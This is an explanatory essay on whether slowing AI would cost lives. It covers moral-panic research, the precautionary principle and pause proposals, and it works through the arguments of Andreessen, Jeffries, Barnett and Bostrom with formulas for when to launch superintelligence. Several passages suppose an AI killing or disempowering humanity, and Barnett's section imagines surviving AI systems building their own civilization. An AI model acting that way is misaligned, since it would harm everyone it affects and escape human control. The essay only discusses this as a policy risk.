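# Technology Panics and the Human Cost of Slowing AI

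## What the dispute is about

Governments often restrict a new technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. Some writers argue that restrictions driven by public fear have killed large numbers of people. They point to patients who died before a medicine reached them, children who went without a more nourishing crop, and people who breathed coal smoke because their country stopped building nuclear plants. They say that slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would repeat the mistake on a larger scale. They believe advanced AI will speed up medical research, so each year of delay will mean the deaths of people whom a cure would have saved.

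Some of their critics accept that people will die because of delay but think it is justified, because advanced AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity. Others dispute the history, denying either that fear led to the restrictions or that the restrictions caused the deaths.

Much of the dispute is about how many deaths and how much suffering a technology would have prevented if a restriction had not delayed it. Nobody can observe this, so researchers have to estimate it using a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the restriction. Suppose a technology would save 10,000 lives a year and arrives three years late. The toll is 30,000 only if producers could have supplied everyone from the first day and nothing else would have helped the same people. If supply would have reached only half of them, the toll is 15,000. If the three years were spent fixing a fault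 that would have killed some users, the toll is lower still.

### Moral panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen (1972) gave the debate its best-known term, "moral panic", in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*. Cohen studied the British reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups whose disturbances at seaside towns in the early 1960s alarmed the press and the authorities. The opening chapter, *Deviance and Moral Panics*, describes a typical sequence. A condition or group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The mass media stereotype it, editors, bishops and politicians speak out against it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The condition then disappears, fades from view for a while, or gets worse. Some panics lead to new laws, while others are remembered only in folklore.

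David Garland's *On the concept of moral panic* (2008) summarizes a later textbook that lists five marks of a panic: concern, hostility towards the supposed culprits, broad consensus, disproportion, and a sudden rise and fall. Disproportion matters most, since a large reaction to a large threat is not a panic. Garland also separates alarm about morals from fear of material hazards such as nuclear disaster or global warming, but warns that people can exaggerate the distinction. Arguments about technology usually ignore this distinction. In those arguments, a moral panic is any wave of public alarm out of proportion to the threat, usually spread by media and campaigners, and a fear-driven restriction is a ban, delay or heavy regulation that a government adopts mainly because of such alarm.

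In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben extended the idea to new technologies. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston, after studying hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Researchers later asked nearly the same questions about comic books, then television, video games and social media.

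Orben divides the cycle into four stages. People become worried about a technology that is spreading fast, especially among the young. Politicians gain credit by taking up the worry and ask scientists to find answers. The scientists have no shared theory to build on, so they start from scratch. Before they can produce usable evidence, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead. This cycle can lead to restrictions, as it did with comic books. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment. His work helped bring about restrictive legislation, but adolescent aggression remained a problem.

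This history supports less than people sometimes take from it. Orben's cases are mostly leisure technologies, and the losses Orben describes are wasted research and late, ineffective policy, not deaths. To show that panics kill, a writer needs cases in which the feared technology would have saved lives. Orben also doesn't infer that new technologies are harmless, and warns that seriously harmful ones may not have been invented yet, but that "it is just a matter of time until they are".

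Calling a fear a panic therefore leaves open whether the danger is real. In the introduction to the third edition of *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, Cohen writes that the term implies that people have exaggerated the extent or significance of the thing they fear, either in itself or compared with more serious problems, not that the thing does not exist. One of Cohen's examples combines a real horror with a false explanation. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Liverpool murdered a two-year-old, James Bulger. Newspapers linked the crime to a horror video, *Child's Play 3*, which the father of one of the boys had supposedly rented, and Scotland's largest video chain burnt its copies. Four months later a senior police officer disclosed that checks on the families' homes and rental records had found no sign that anyone there had watched it.

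Experts who suspect a panic can also be wrong. Garland describes how Philip Jenkins, who has written several books on moral panics, began researching child pornography on the internet expecting to debunk the alarm about it. Jenkins found a great deal of such material, much of it worse than most people could imagine, and ended up trying to raise public concern.

Explaining why people fear a technology does not show whether it is harmful. In *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler study how personal experience shapes which technologies people think threaten the young, and they explicitly make no claim about whether any of those technologies is harmful. According to *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, it would not be unprecedented for some current concerns about AI to fade with familiarity, as earlier alarm about portable cameras did. That possibility is a reason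 to examine each concern, but it doesn't show which ones will fade.

### Two errors

A regulator who must decide before the evidence is complete can make a mistake by restricting a technology that was safe or beneficial overall (a false alarm) or by failing to restrict a harmful one in time (a late response).

| | The technology is harmful overall | The technology is safe or beneficial overall |
|---|---|---|
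| **The regulator restricts it** | People escape the harm | False alarm: people suffer or die for want of it |
| **The regulator allows it** | Late response: people suffer or die because of it | People get the benefit on time |

There are recorded cases of both overreaction and underreaction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a critic of excessive caution, but his *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) cites a volume of case studies in which governments moved too slowly on asbestos, the synthetic hormone DES, sulfur dioxide and the petrol additive MTBE. Cohen later wrote about underreaction too, which he called denial. Garland observes that sociologists now have terms for overreaction and underreaction but none for an appropriate reaction, although every charge of panic assumes some idea of what an appropriate reaction would have been.

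The victims of a false alarm are usually harder to see. The French economist Frédéric Bastiat gave the classic explanation in 1850, with a story about a shopkeeper whose son breaks a window. Onlookers watch the glazier earn six francs and conclude that the accident is good for trade. They do not see the shoes the shopkeeper would have bought with the money, or the shoemaker who loses the sale. Bastiat wanted economists to count the unseen effect along with the seen one.

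When a newly approved drug poisons a patient, the harm is visible. The patient can be identified, has a doctor who can testify and may have a lawyer. When a patient dies while the drug is still under review, the death certificate records the disease as the cause. In most cases nobody knows which patients the drug would have saved, so a reporter can't find their families and tell them that the regulator was to blame.

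The way people judge risk widens the gap. Sunstein cites the finding that people dislike losses far more than they like gains of the same size, so a new harm matters more to them than a missed benefit. People also judge a risk by how easily they can think of examples, and a poisoning is easier to recall than a benefit that never came. Identifiable victims add to public alarm. Cohen lists a "suitable victim", someone the public can identify with, among the ingredients of a successful panic. He describes how the British press kept returning for years to the death of Leah Betts, an eighteen-year-old who died in 1995 after taking an ecstasy tablet.

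The difference is one of degree. Asbestos causes cancers that appear decades after exposure, so its victims were also hard to see when a decision would have helped them most. In the dispute over AI, the difference nearly disappears. Both sides ask the public to give weight to people nobody can name, either patients who would die because a cure came late or victims of a catastrophe that has not happened.

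### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, a familiar response to uncertainty, holds that serious possible harm can justify restriction before anyone has proved the harm. Some versions are much stronger than others. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which scientists, officials and activists issued at a 1998 meeting, goes further. It covers threats of harm in general, does not require measures to be cost-effective, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

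Sunstein accepts the Rio wording. No sensible society waits for certainty before it acts, and people buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire. Sunstein objects to the strong version, under which a merely possible danger to people or to nature is enough to require regulation, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Sunstein argues that this version gives no guidance, because "it forbids all courses of action, including inaction."

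One of Sunstein's examples is a government proposal to lower the permitted level of arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. Estimates of the lives saved ranged from about five a year to more than a hundred. Read strictly, the precautionary principle seems to require the lower limit. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that the expense would close some local water companies and send their customers to private wells, where the arsenic was worse. Since the lower limit might also kill people, the principle rules it out too. The same problem arises with medicines. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but withholds good ones, so people can defend either longer or shorter testing as cautious.

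Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives an answer because they look at only some of the risks. They notice the hazard of the new technology and overlook the hazards of doing without it, often partly because they believe nature is benign.

Defenders of the principle can partly answer this by pointing to the full Wingspread statement, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Precautionary Principles* quotes. The statement also requires decision-makers to examine the full range of alternatives, including no action. Anyone who does this will find the arsenic in the wells, but they must still weigh one risk against another, and the principle gives them little help with that.

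Sunstein's objection applies to both sides of the AI dispute. Those who want developers to prove their systems safe before building them must account for the patients who may die in the meantime, while those who want governments to prove the danger before slowing anything must account for the chance that the proof comes too late. Sunstein thinks a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention", and exempts truly catastrophic harms from the warning against vast spending on very improbable ones. Both sides therefore need to estimate how likely and how large each harm is, rather than rely on the burden of proof to settle the question.

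Waiting for better estimates also has drawbacks. Orben considers the precautionary principle extreme and fears that it would hinder useful technology, but also draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are plain, society has built so much around it that controlling it is slow and expensive. In a more recent *Science* paper, reported by the University of Cambridge, Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University add that technology companies use slow research and the resulting lack of firm evidence to resist regulation. Orben proposes adopting policies early, then monitoring and correcting them. This approach suits social media better than it suits the most feared AI risks, since nobody could correct a policy after a catastrophe that left humans with no control. Deaths caused by delaying AI are also irreversible, but a government that finds it has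 been too cautious can at least prevent more of them.

### What the AI proposals ask for

People often use the word "pause" for proposals that would have very different drawbacks. A fixed pause stops the training or deployment of more capable systems for a set time. In the best-known example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization, published an open letter in March 2023 to ask laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A slowdown, which supporters also call pacing, lets development continue at a deliberately reduced speed.

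A halt until safety is shown ends when a condition is met rather than on a set date. In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Developers bear the burden of proof, as in the Wingspread wording, and the length of the halt depends on how hard the conditions are to meet. A ban of unlimited length has no condition for ending it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, came close to proposing one in 2023 when he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

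The proposals would delay a cure that depends on progress in AI by different amounts. A one-year pause would postpone it by about a year. Four years at half speed would accomplish two years' work and postpone it by about two years, so a slowdown can cause a longer delay than a pause. A halt that lasts until a condition is met might last six months or fifty years, and under a permanent ban the cure would never come through AI progress. Scope matters as much as length, because a ban on superintelligence alone would leave researchers free to use existing systems and build specialized ones for medicine.

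By late 2026, proposals to slow AI development had moved from the margins of the industry to its center. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) described it as a request that the US government develop tools to slow AI if needed. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported it as a call to slow down outright, which is a stronger demand. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slower pace. Isaac's *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed.

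## The case that fear of technology has killed people

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that developing and spreading AI is a moral obligation, three years before the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace. He predicted that every scientist would have an AI collaborator and that people would take on challenges as large as curing all diseases. Andreessen has money at stake because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups. His essay is the best-known version of the claim that slowing AI would kill people, and other writers have added historical cases and figures to it.

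### Alarm as a recurring pattern

Andreessen claims that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, and lists electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. For evidence he cites the Pessimists Archive, a project that documents such panics. He adds two recent scares about jobs, over outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s. Pundits and technology executives predicted mass unemployment, yet by late 2019, he writes, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

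He concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. But he argues that panic inflates a concern and makes the serious part harder to deal with. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* similarly accepts that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics discuss them calmly, but argues that scare tactics crowd out reasoned debate and push policymakers towards extreme restrictions.

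Andreessen explains how alarm turns into law with an idea that economists named after American Prohibition. "Baptists" sincerely believe that society needs a restriction, while "bootleggers" make money from it. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail, but by his account those banks are now much larger than when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010. In AI, he says, the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that shut out start-ups and open-source competitors.

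He accepts that attacking people's motives isn't enough, and also argues directly that AI will not turn on humanity. He calls the fear that it will decide to kill people "a profound category error", because he sees AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, and says it has no goals because it isn't alive. He says those who fear it can't name a testable hypothesis or explain how anyone would know that danger was near. He traces their fear to old stories such as the Prometheus myth and *Frankenstein*, and compares their movement to an apocalypse cult. He grants only the risk that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will misuse AI, and would counter it with existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI.

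In his June 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen writes little about patients who would die waiting. He considers the greatest risk to be that China will come to dominate AI. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (Guzman, 2023) reported the essay mainly as a demand that people stop "freaking out".

### From delay to deaths

Andreessen (2023) made the claim about deaths four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He writes that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and that AI can fix scores of common causes of death, including road accidents, pandemics and soldiers' mistaken fire on their own side. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he writes, and he calls it "a form of murder" when people die because someone blocked the AI that would have saved them.

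The word "any" makes this a very strong claim, covering a six-month pause as well as a permanent ban, and even a delay that developers use to make a system safer. He doesn't estimate how many people would die. Elsewhere in the manifesto he writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, which is hard to reconcile with a charge of murder. Whether preventing a cure is the same as killing is a moral question that can't be answered from the historical record.

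Andreessen's main historical example is nuclear power. He believes that people invented the precautionary principle to stop the large-scale use of civilian reactors, and calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He says President Nixon was right to call in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. Unlike Sunstein, who objects only to the strong version of the principle, Andreessen wants to discard it altogether.

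A critic in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI might end. The first question matters because most proposals target the most capable general-purpose systems, and medical progress may not depend on those. Andreessen Horowitz still promotes the manifesto. On January 1, 2026, it reposted a 2023 podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, in which the firm's two founders discuss it.

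### The cases and their figures

Daniel Jeffries gives the numbers that Andreessen leaves out. In Freethink's *Technophobia has a body count*, he argues that activists publicize the harm a technology might do and ignore the good that people lose without it. "Opportunity cost is invisible," he writes, making the same point as Bastiat did with the shoes the shopkeeper never bought. Jeffries presents four main cases, and the figures below are his claims.

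The largest estimates are for nuclear power. Jeffries writes that in 2013 researchers from NASA and Columbia University calculated that America's reactors had prevented 1.8 million premature deaths since 1971. If the United States had doubled or tripled its fleet since the 1970s, he claims, it would have prevented another two to four million. Multiplying the 1.8 million gives roughly that range, but the 2013 estimate was for reactors worldwide, so it can't be scaled up this way for one country. He blames the protests of the 1960s and 1970s, a new regulator that put minimizing risk ahead of growth, and the reaction to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody. By his figures, nuclear energy has killed fewer than 2,800 people in its history, while pollution from fossil-fuel power plants kills between 1.1 million and 2.55 million every year.

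The second case is stem cells, which scientists can turn into many kinds of tissue. In August 2001 President George W. Bush froze federal funding for embryonic stem cell lines, and the freeze lasted until 2009. Jeffries cites a 2011 paper's estimate that the freeze delayed the first human therapies for type 1 diabetes and macular degeneration, an eye disease, by at least five years. He also says stem cells could save some of the 17.9 million people who die of heart disease each year, but doesn't estimate how many deaths the freeze caused. The people behind the freeze mostly objected to destroying human embryos. In Garland's terms this was alarm about morals, not fear of a material hazard, so the case shows the harm a restriction can do but not much about how people misjudge danger.

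Jeffries's main example among genetically modified crops is Golden Rice, which two European scientists designed to combat vitamin A deficiency. They had a prototype in 1999, and he says the rice was good enough by 2005 to make a real difference to public health. No country approved commercial growing until 2021, when the Philippines did, and it withdrew its approval three years later. Meanwhile, he writes, the deficiency was blinding half a million children a year. He accuses Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other groups of frightening African delegates during talks on the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the movement of modified organisms between countries. He also says regulators have not yet approved any of the modified bananas that resist a disease that can destroy a farmer's whole crop.

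His last case, opposition to messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, is still unfolding. Operation Warp Speed, the American program that ordered Covid vaccines while trials were still running, delivered them in nine months, whereas a vaccine usually takes a decade. Some of them used mRNA, which researchers are now testing against HIV, Zika and cancer. Jeffries complains that members of Congress have drafted bills for a moratorium on the technology and that the Trump administration has cut funding for HIV vaccine trials. Opponents of the most prominent trial point out that 7% to 18% of participants developed hives, but Jeffries argues that anyone would prefer hives to dying of AIDS.

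Only the nuclear case has an estimate of the deaths that a restriction caused. The figure for stem cells is in years. The figure of half a million blinded children covers all those blinded by vitamin A deficiency, and Golden Rice would have reached only some of them. Most of the harm from restricting mRNA vaccines is still to come.

Jeffries also believes that delays compound. Clear glass made eyeglasses possible, eyeglasses led to the microscope, and the microscope led to the germ theory of disease, so a delay at any step would have held up everything after it. AI is now speeding up the design of proteins, which should lead to better medicines. He concludes that a decade of cuts to basic research, or of laws passed "out of fantasy fears of AI killing us all", would set progress back by far more than ten years. If so, multiplying the lives saved per year by the length of a delay underestimates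 the deaths it causes. He accepts some regulation if it causes only minor delays and requires proof of harm first. In his view, engineers make a technology safe by building it, testing it, breaking it and trying again.

### Covid as a precedent

As calls to slow AI spread in September 2026, some opponents compared fear of AI to the panic over Covid. The Patriot Post's *AI Panic & COVID* (2026) called for "a pause on the AI panic" instead of a pause on AI. Nine days later, Michael Lind (2026) made the same comparison in the headline of *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, and the subheading warned against rushed regulation.

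Lind argues mainly that existing law, with some changes, is enough to deal with AI. He starts from an unlikely agreement between President Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Trump had written that the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with bad uses of AI. Khan had written that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous or defective products. Lind says that supporters of industry self-regulation and supporters of a comprehensive new AI law both mistakenly treat AI as a single technology, when it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security. "There is no 'one' AI," he writes. On this view, it makes little sense to slow AI as a whole, whether or not earlier panics killed anyone.

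Other writers use Covid to argue that experts exaggerate. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recalls a pundit's 2019 warning of a pandemic with tens of millions of deaths in quick succession, and says that Covid killed 7 million in three years. That figure counts only confirmed deaths. Estimates that include unrecorded deaths are much higher, so the warning was closer to the truth than the comparison suggests. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* argues instead that experts handled the pandemic badly, as they did the financial crisis, and that there is no reason to let them oversee AI.

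Jeffries draws almost the opposite lesson from the pandemic. He thinks it showed how many people a fast-moving technology can help, and that the irrational fear came afterwards, from opponents of the vaccines. Anyone who calls alarm about AI "the new Covid panic" therefore has to say which reaction to Covid was the panic, what it led governments to do, and who was worse off as a result.

### The argument in five steps

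None of these writers sets out the whole argument in order. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Most past alarms about new technologies were wrong or greatly exaggerated.
2. These alarms caused governments to ban, delay or heavily regulate the technologies.
3. The restrictions killed people whom the technologies would have saved.
4. The alarm about AI is of the same kind.
5. So restricting AI will probably kill people.

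Establishing the first premise requires a sample of alarms chosen without knowing how they turned out, and a count of how many proved right. Examples of failed alarms aren't enough, no matter how many there are. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the Pessimists Archive. The alarms in the sample must also be about technology. CSIS lists the population bomb and peak oil among the catastrophes that never came, but those were fears of scarcity.

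Support for the second premise has to come from the record of particular decisions. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article that opposes rapid lawmaking for new technologies, cites Sunstein on lawmakers' tendency to legislate out of fear. That makes the premise plausible in general, but a government can also drop a technology because it costs too much or demand falls. The order of events can help separate these causes. Jeffries writes that the United States broke ground on no new reactor between 1977 and 2013. The Three Mile Island accident came in 1979, too late to have started the gap, so the case depends more on whether the earlier protests and the new regulator did. The stem cell freeze is easier to explain because one president announced it and gave his reasons.

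The third premise requires a counterfactual for each case. For Golden Rice, a researcher would have to estimate when farmers could have started growing it, how many children at risk would have eaten it, and how many of those children got vitamin A from another source. For nuclear power, the researcher would have to estimate how many more reactors utilities would have built and how much coal those reactors would have replaced. In each case, the researcher would also have to subtract the deaths the technology would have caused.

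The hardest question is what counts as "the same kind" of alarm. Two alarms can both come with frightening headlines and confident experts when only one of the dangers is real. The fourth premise therefore requires a feature that distinguished false alarms from true ones at the time, and evidence that the alarm about AI shares that feature with the false ones. Andreessen offers two candidates when he says that the fear is untestable and rests on a mistake about what AI is. He also has to explain why some of the people who build AI share the fear, and he suggests that they are exaggerating the importance of their own work or hoping for rules that protect them from competitors. The executives' call for a slower pace in 2026 fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that they have seen something worrying. One test is whether the restrictions they support would hurt their own companies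 more than their rivals.

The conclusion also depends on timing, because a pause kills only if AI would have saved people who die before the delayed benefits reach them. Even then, someone could accept all five steps and still want to slow AI, because the conclusion leaves out the people a restriction would save. Premise 4 allows Andreessen and Jeffries to leave them out. If the alarm about AI is false, a slowdown would prevent no catastrophe, and the patients who die waiting are the only people whose lives are at stake.

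## The case that delaying AI costs the lives of people now alive

Someone can believe that advanced AI might kill everyone and still oppose slowing it down. Unlike Andreessen and Jeffries, Matthew Barnett and Nick Bostrom count the people a slowdown might save. They compare the deaths a catastrophe would cause, weighted by its probability, with the deaths from illness and old age during the wait for safer AI. Their argument depends on estimates about AI and medicine, so it would hold even if every past alarm about technology had been justified.

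### Barnett's trade-off

Barnett made this case in 2025 to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them want to slow AI. In one exchange he supposed that AI had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve that chance. About 68 million people would die in each of those years. If AI-enabled medicine could have saved them all, the pause would cause 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of everyone alive, to remove a 1% risk. By the same arithmetic, even a two-year pause would do more harm than good. His opponent accepted that a pause is bad for existing people if it lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but expected a larger reduction.

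Matthew Barnett (2026) set out the reasoning in full in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. Longtermists hold that the effects of our choices on the very distant future matter enormously. Many rely on Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which argued that extinction would prevent more than 10^23 future lives, so even a tiny cut in its probability is worth more than saving billions of people through faster progress.

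Barnett replies that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, and that people would reject such a calculation if someone used it to justify a war. He also thinks Bostrom's argument applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid would leave a dead planet, whereas AI systems that killed humanity would presumably survive and might build their own civilization. Many people would not accept those systems as humanity's successors. But if Barnett is right that the far future can't settle the matter, we are left comparing the eight billion people AI might kill with the billions it might save.

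Barnett then argues that anyone who fears AI should also expect great benefits from it. Most accounts of how AI could cause extinction assume that it will be extraordinarily capable. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, AI quickly develops molecular machines as sophisticated as living cells. Barnett points out that such technology could also cure aging.

This argument is more persuasive about what AI could eventually do than about how soon. A cure, unlike a weapon, has to go through trials, factories and hospitals. Barnett makes a similar point in a reply to a reader who suggested speeding up medical AI while slowing general systems. He writes that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they depended on industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He concludes that specialized medical AI won't be enough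 and that medicine needs general-purpose AI workers, which are also the systems people fear most. This is an answer to the critic in Fortune who asked whether anyone was proposing to slow AI in medicine, but it also suggests that cures would still take years to arrive after the AI did.

Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would refuse a ten-year delay for a one-point cut, because nearly a billion people who might have lived much longer would die in the meantime. That figure looks high. At 170,000 deaths a day, the number Bostrom uses, about 620 million people would die of all causes in ten years, and Barnett's earlier estimate was 680 million. The lower figures don't change his verdict on either example.

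Most realistic proposals fall between those examples, so the answer depends on how much safer a year of delay would make AI. Barnett thinks the gain would be very small. Like Jeffries, he argues that technologies become safe through use, and he cites aircraft, elevators and anesthesia. He expects AI to follow the same path, and wrote in January 2026 that he saw no evidence that the good behavior of current models was a deception. He also thinks extinction is very unlikely even without a delay. These are claims about the facts, and someone who accepts his method but expects a year of safety research to achieve a lot should favor the delay.

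### The surgery analogy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the comparison into a series of mathematical models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Barnett argues against Bostrom's 2003 essay, but in this paper Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice.

Bostrom compares the decision to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease considering a bypass operation. The patient might die during surgery. Without surgery, the chance of dying on any given day is small, but the disease will probably be fatal within months. A successful operation would give the patient many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks other writers are wrong to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a player who refuses to pull the trigger goes home healthy.

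Bostrom argues that humanity is like a patient with a fatal illness, because 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive is due to die within decades. He replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone will also die if nobody builds superintelligent AI.

Like the patient, people may be able to wait for a better surgeon, so the analogy doesn't settle whether to operate today, in five years or never. Bostrom models the choice between now and never separately from the choice of date. The analogy also doesn't settle who may consent on behalf of eight billion people.

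### Now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. It uses five quantities:

- x is the catastrophe probability, which here means the chance that the launch kills everyone.
- m0 is the mortality hazard today, the average person's chance of dying in a given year.
- m1 is the mortality hazard after a successful launch.
- q0 is the quality of a year of life today.
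- q1 is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

If the hazard stays the same every year, a person can expect to live 1/m more years. A hazard of 1 in 40, for instance, gives 40 years. Without superintelligence, then, the average person can expect q0/m0 in quality-adjusted years. With it, the person has a chance of 1 − x of getting q1/m1, and otherwise gets nothing. Launching now is better if

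(1 − x) · q1/m1 > q0/m0

Multiplying both sides by m1/q1 and rearranging gives Bostrom's rule:

x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

Bostrom takes 40 years as the average remaining life today. For life after a successful launch he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. That gives roughly 1,400 years. With no difference in quality, the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these limits for different assumptions about quality:

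| Remaining life after a successful launch | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% figure comes almost entirely from the size of the assumed gain in lifespan. If success added two years instead of 1,360, the same rule would allow a risk of less than 5%. The model still gives a high limit when radical life extension has only a modest chance. If a safe superintelligence had a one-in-ten chance of delivering the 1,400 years and otherwise left lifespans as they are, the average would be 176 years and the limit would be 77%.

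The model also assumes that the worst outcome of a catastrophe is death for everyone. If some failures would leave people alive in terrible conditions, the acceptable risk is lower. Bostrom notes that a hostile superintelligence might not kill everybody, which would make the acceptable risk higher.

Comparing building superintelligence with never building it counts against a permanent ban, but hardly anyone wants one, so the comparison has little bearing on most proposals to slow AI. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty with no end date, seem to want superintelligence built eventually. Someone who would accept a 50% risk rather than go without superintelligence forever might still prefer to wait ten years and face a 10% risk.

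### What another year of waiting has to achieve

A short calculation shows when waiting pays. Let P be the catastrophe probability if the launch happens today, and let c be the amount by which another year of safety work would cut it. Someone who launches today has a chance of 1 − P of reaching the long life. Someone who waits must first survive the year, with probability 1 − m0, and then has a chance of 1 − P + c. Waiting is better if

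(1 − m0) · (1 − P + c) > 1 − P

which rearranges to

c > m0 · (1 − P) / (1 − m0)

Because m0 is small, the divisor is close to 1, and the condition is roughly

c > m0 · (1 − P)

Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe, P, by more than the share of people who would die during that year and would otherwise have survived the launch. The formula includes the factor 1 − P because people who would have died in the catastrophe lose very little by dying a natural death first. The calculation leaves out the value of the year spent waiting, which is tiny compared with 1,400 years.

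Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If the probability of catastrophe is 20%, another year of delay must cut it by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. If the probability is 50%, the required cut is about 1.25 points. The level of risk therefore matters less than how quickly it is falling. Under this model, someone who thinks the risk is 50% and that research can't reduce it has no reason to wait, while someone who thinks it is 10% and will be 5% next year has a strong reason to.

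### Why fast and slow progress both favor an early launch

Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. If the fraction is 10%, a risk of 50% falls to 45% after a year and to 40.5% after two. The cut gets smaller every year, so at some point waiting stops paying. Writing r for the continuous rate of decline, which is −ln(1 − g) when the yearly fraction is g, the risk falls at a rate of r·P. Setting this equal to the cost of waiting, with the small value of the waiting time now included, gives

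r·P = m0·(1 − P) − m1

and so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

If the risk is already below that level, the best choice is to launch at once. The table lists some of Bostrom's waiting times. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows the risk at which waiting is no longer worthwhile.

| Risk removed per year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Waiting stops paying at |
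|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 97% |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

In the column for a starting risk of 50%, both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. If safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, the first year lowers it by half a percentage point while 2.5% of people die, so there is no point in waiting. If the work removes 90% a year, waiting is well worth it, but nearly all the risk is gone in under two years. The long waits occur at rates in between, where progress is fast enough to justify waiting but takes longer to remove most of the risk.

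People launch early both when safety progress is fast and when it is very slow. They launch at about a 1% risk that everyone will die if progress is fast, but at 50% if it is very slow, because by then they have given up on making AI much safer. At the middling rate of 10% a year, they stop waiting when the risk is still almost one in five.

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

The basic model gives a year of life in the thirtieth century the same weight as next year. Many people care less about distant benefits, and economists represent this with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year it lies in the future. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an ordinary remaining life is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much.

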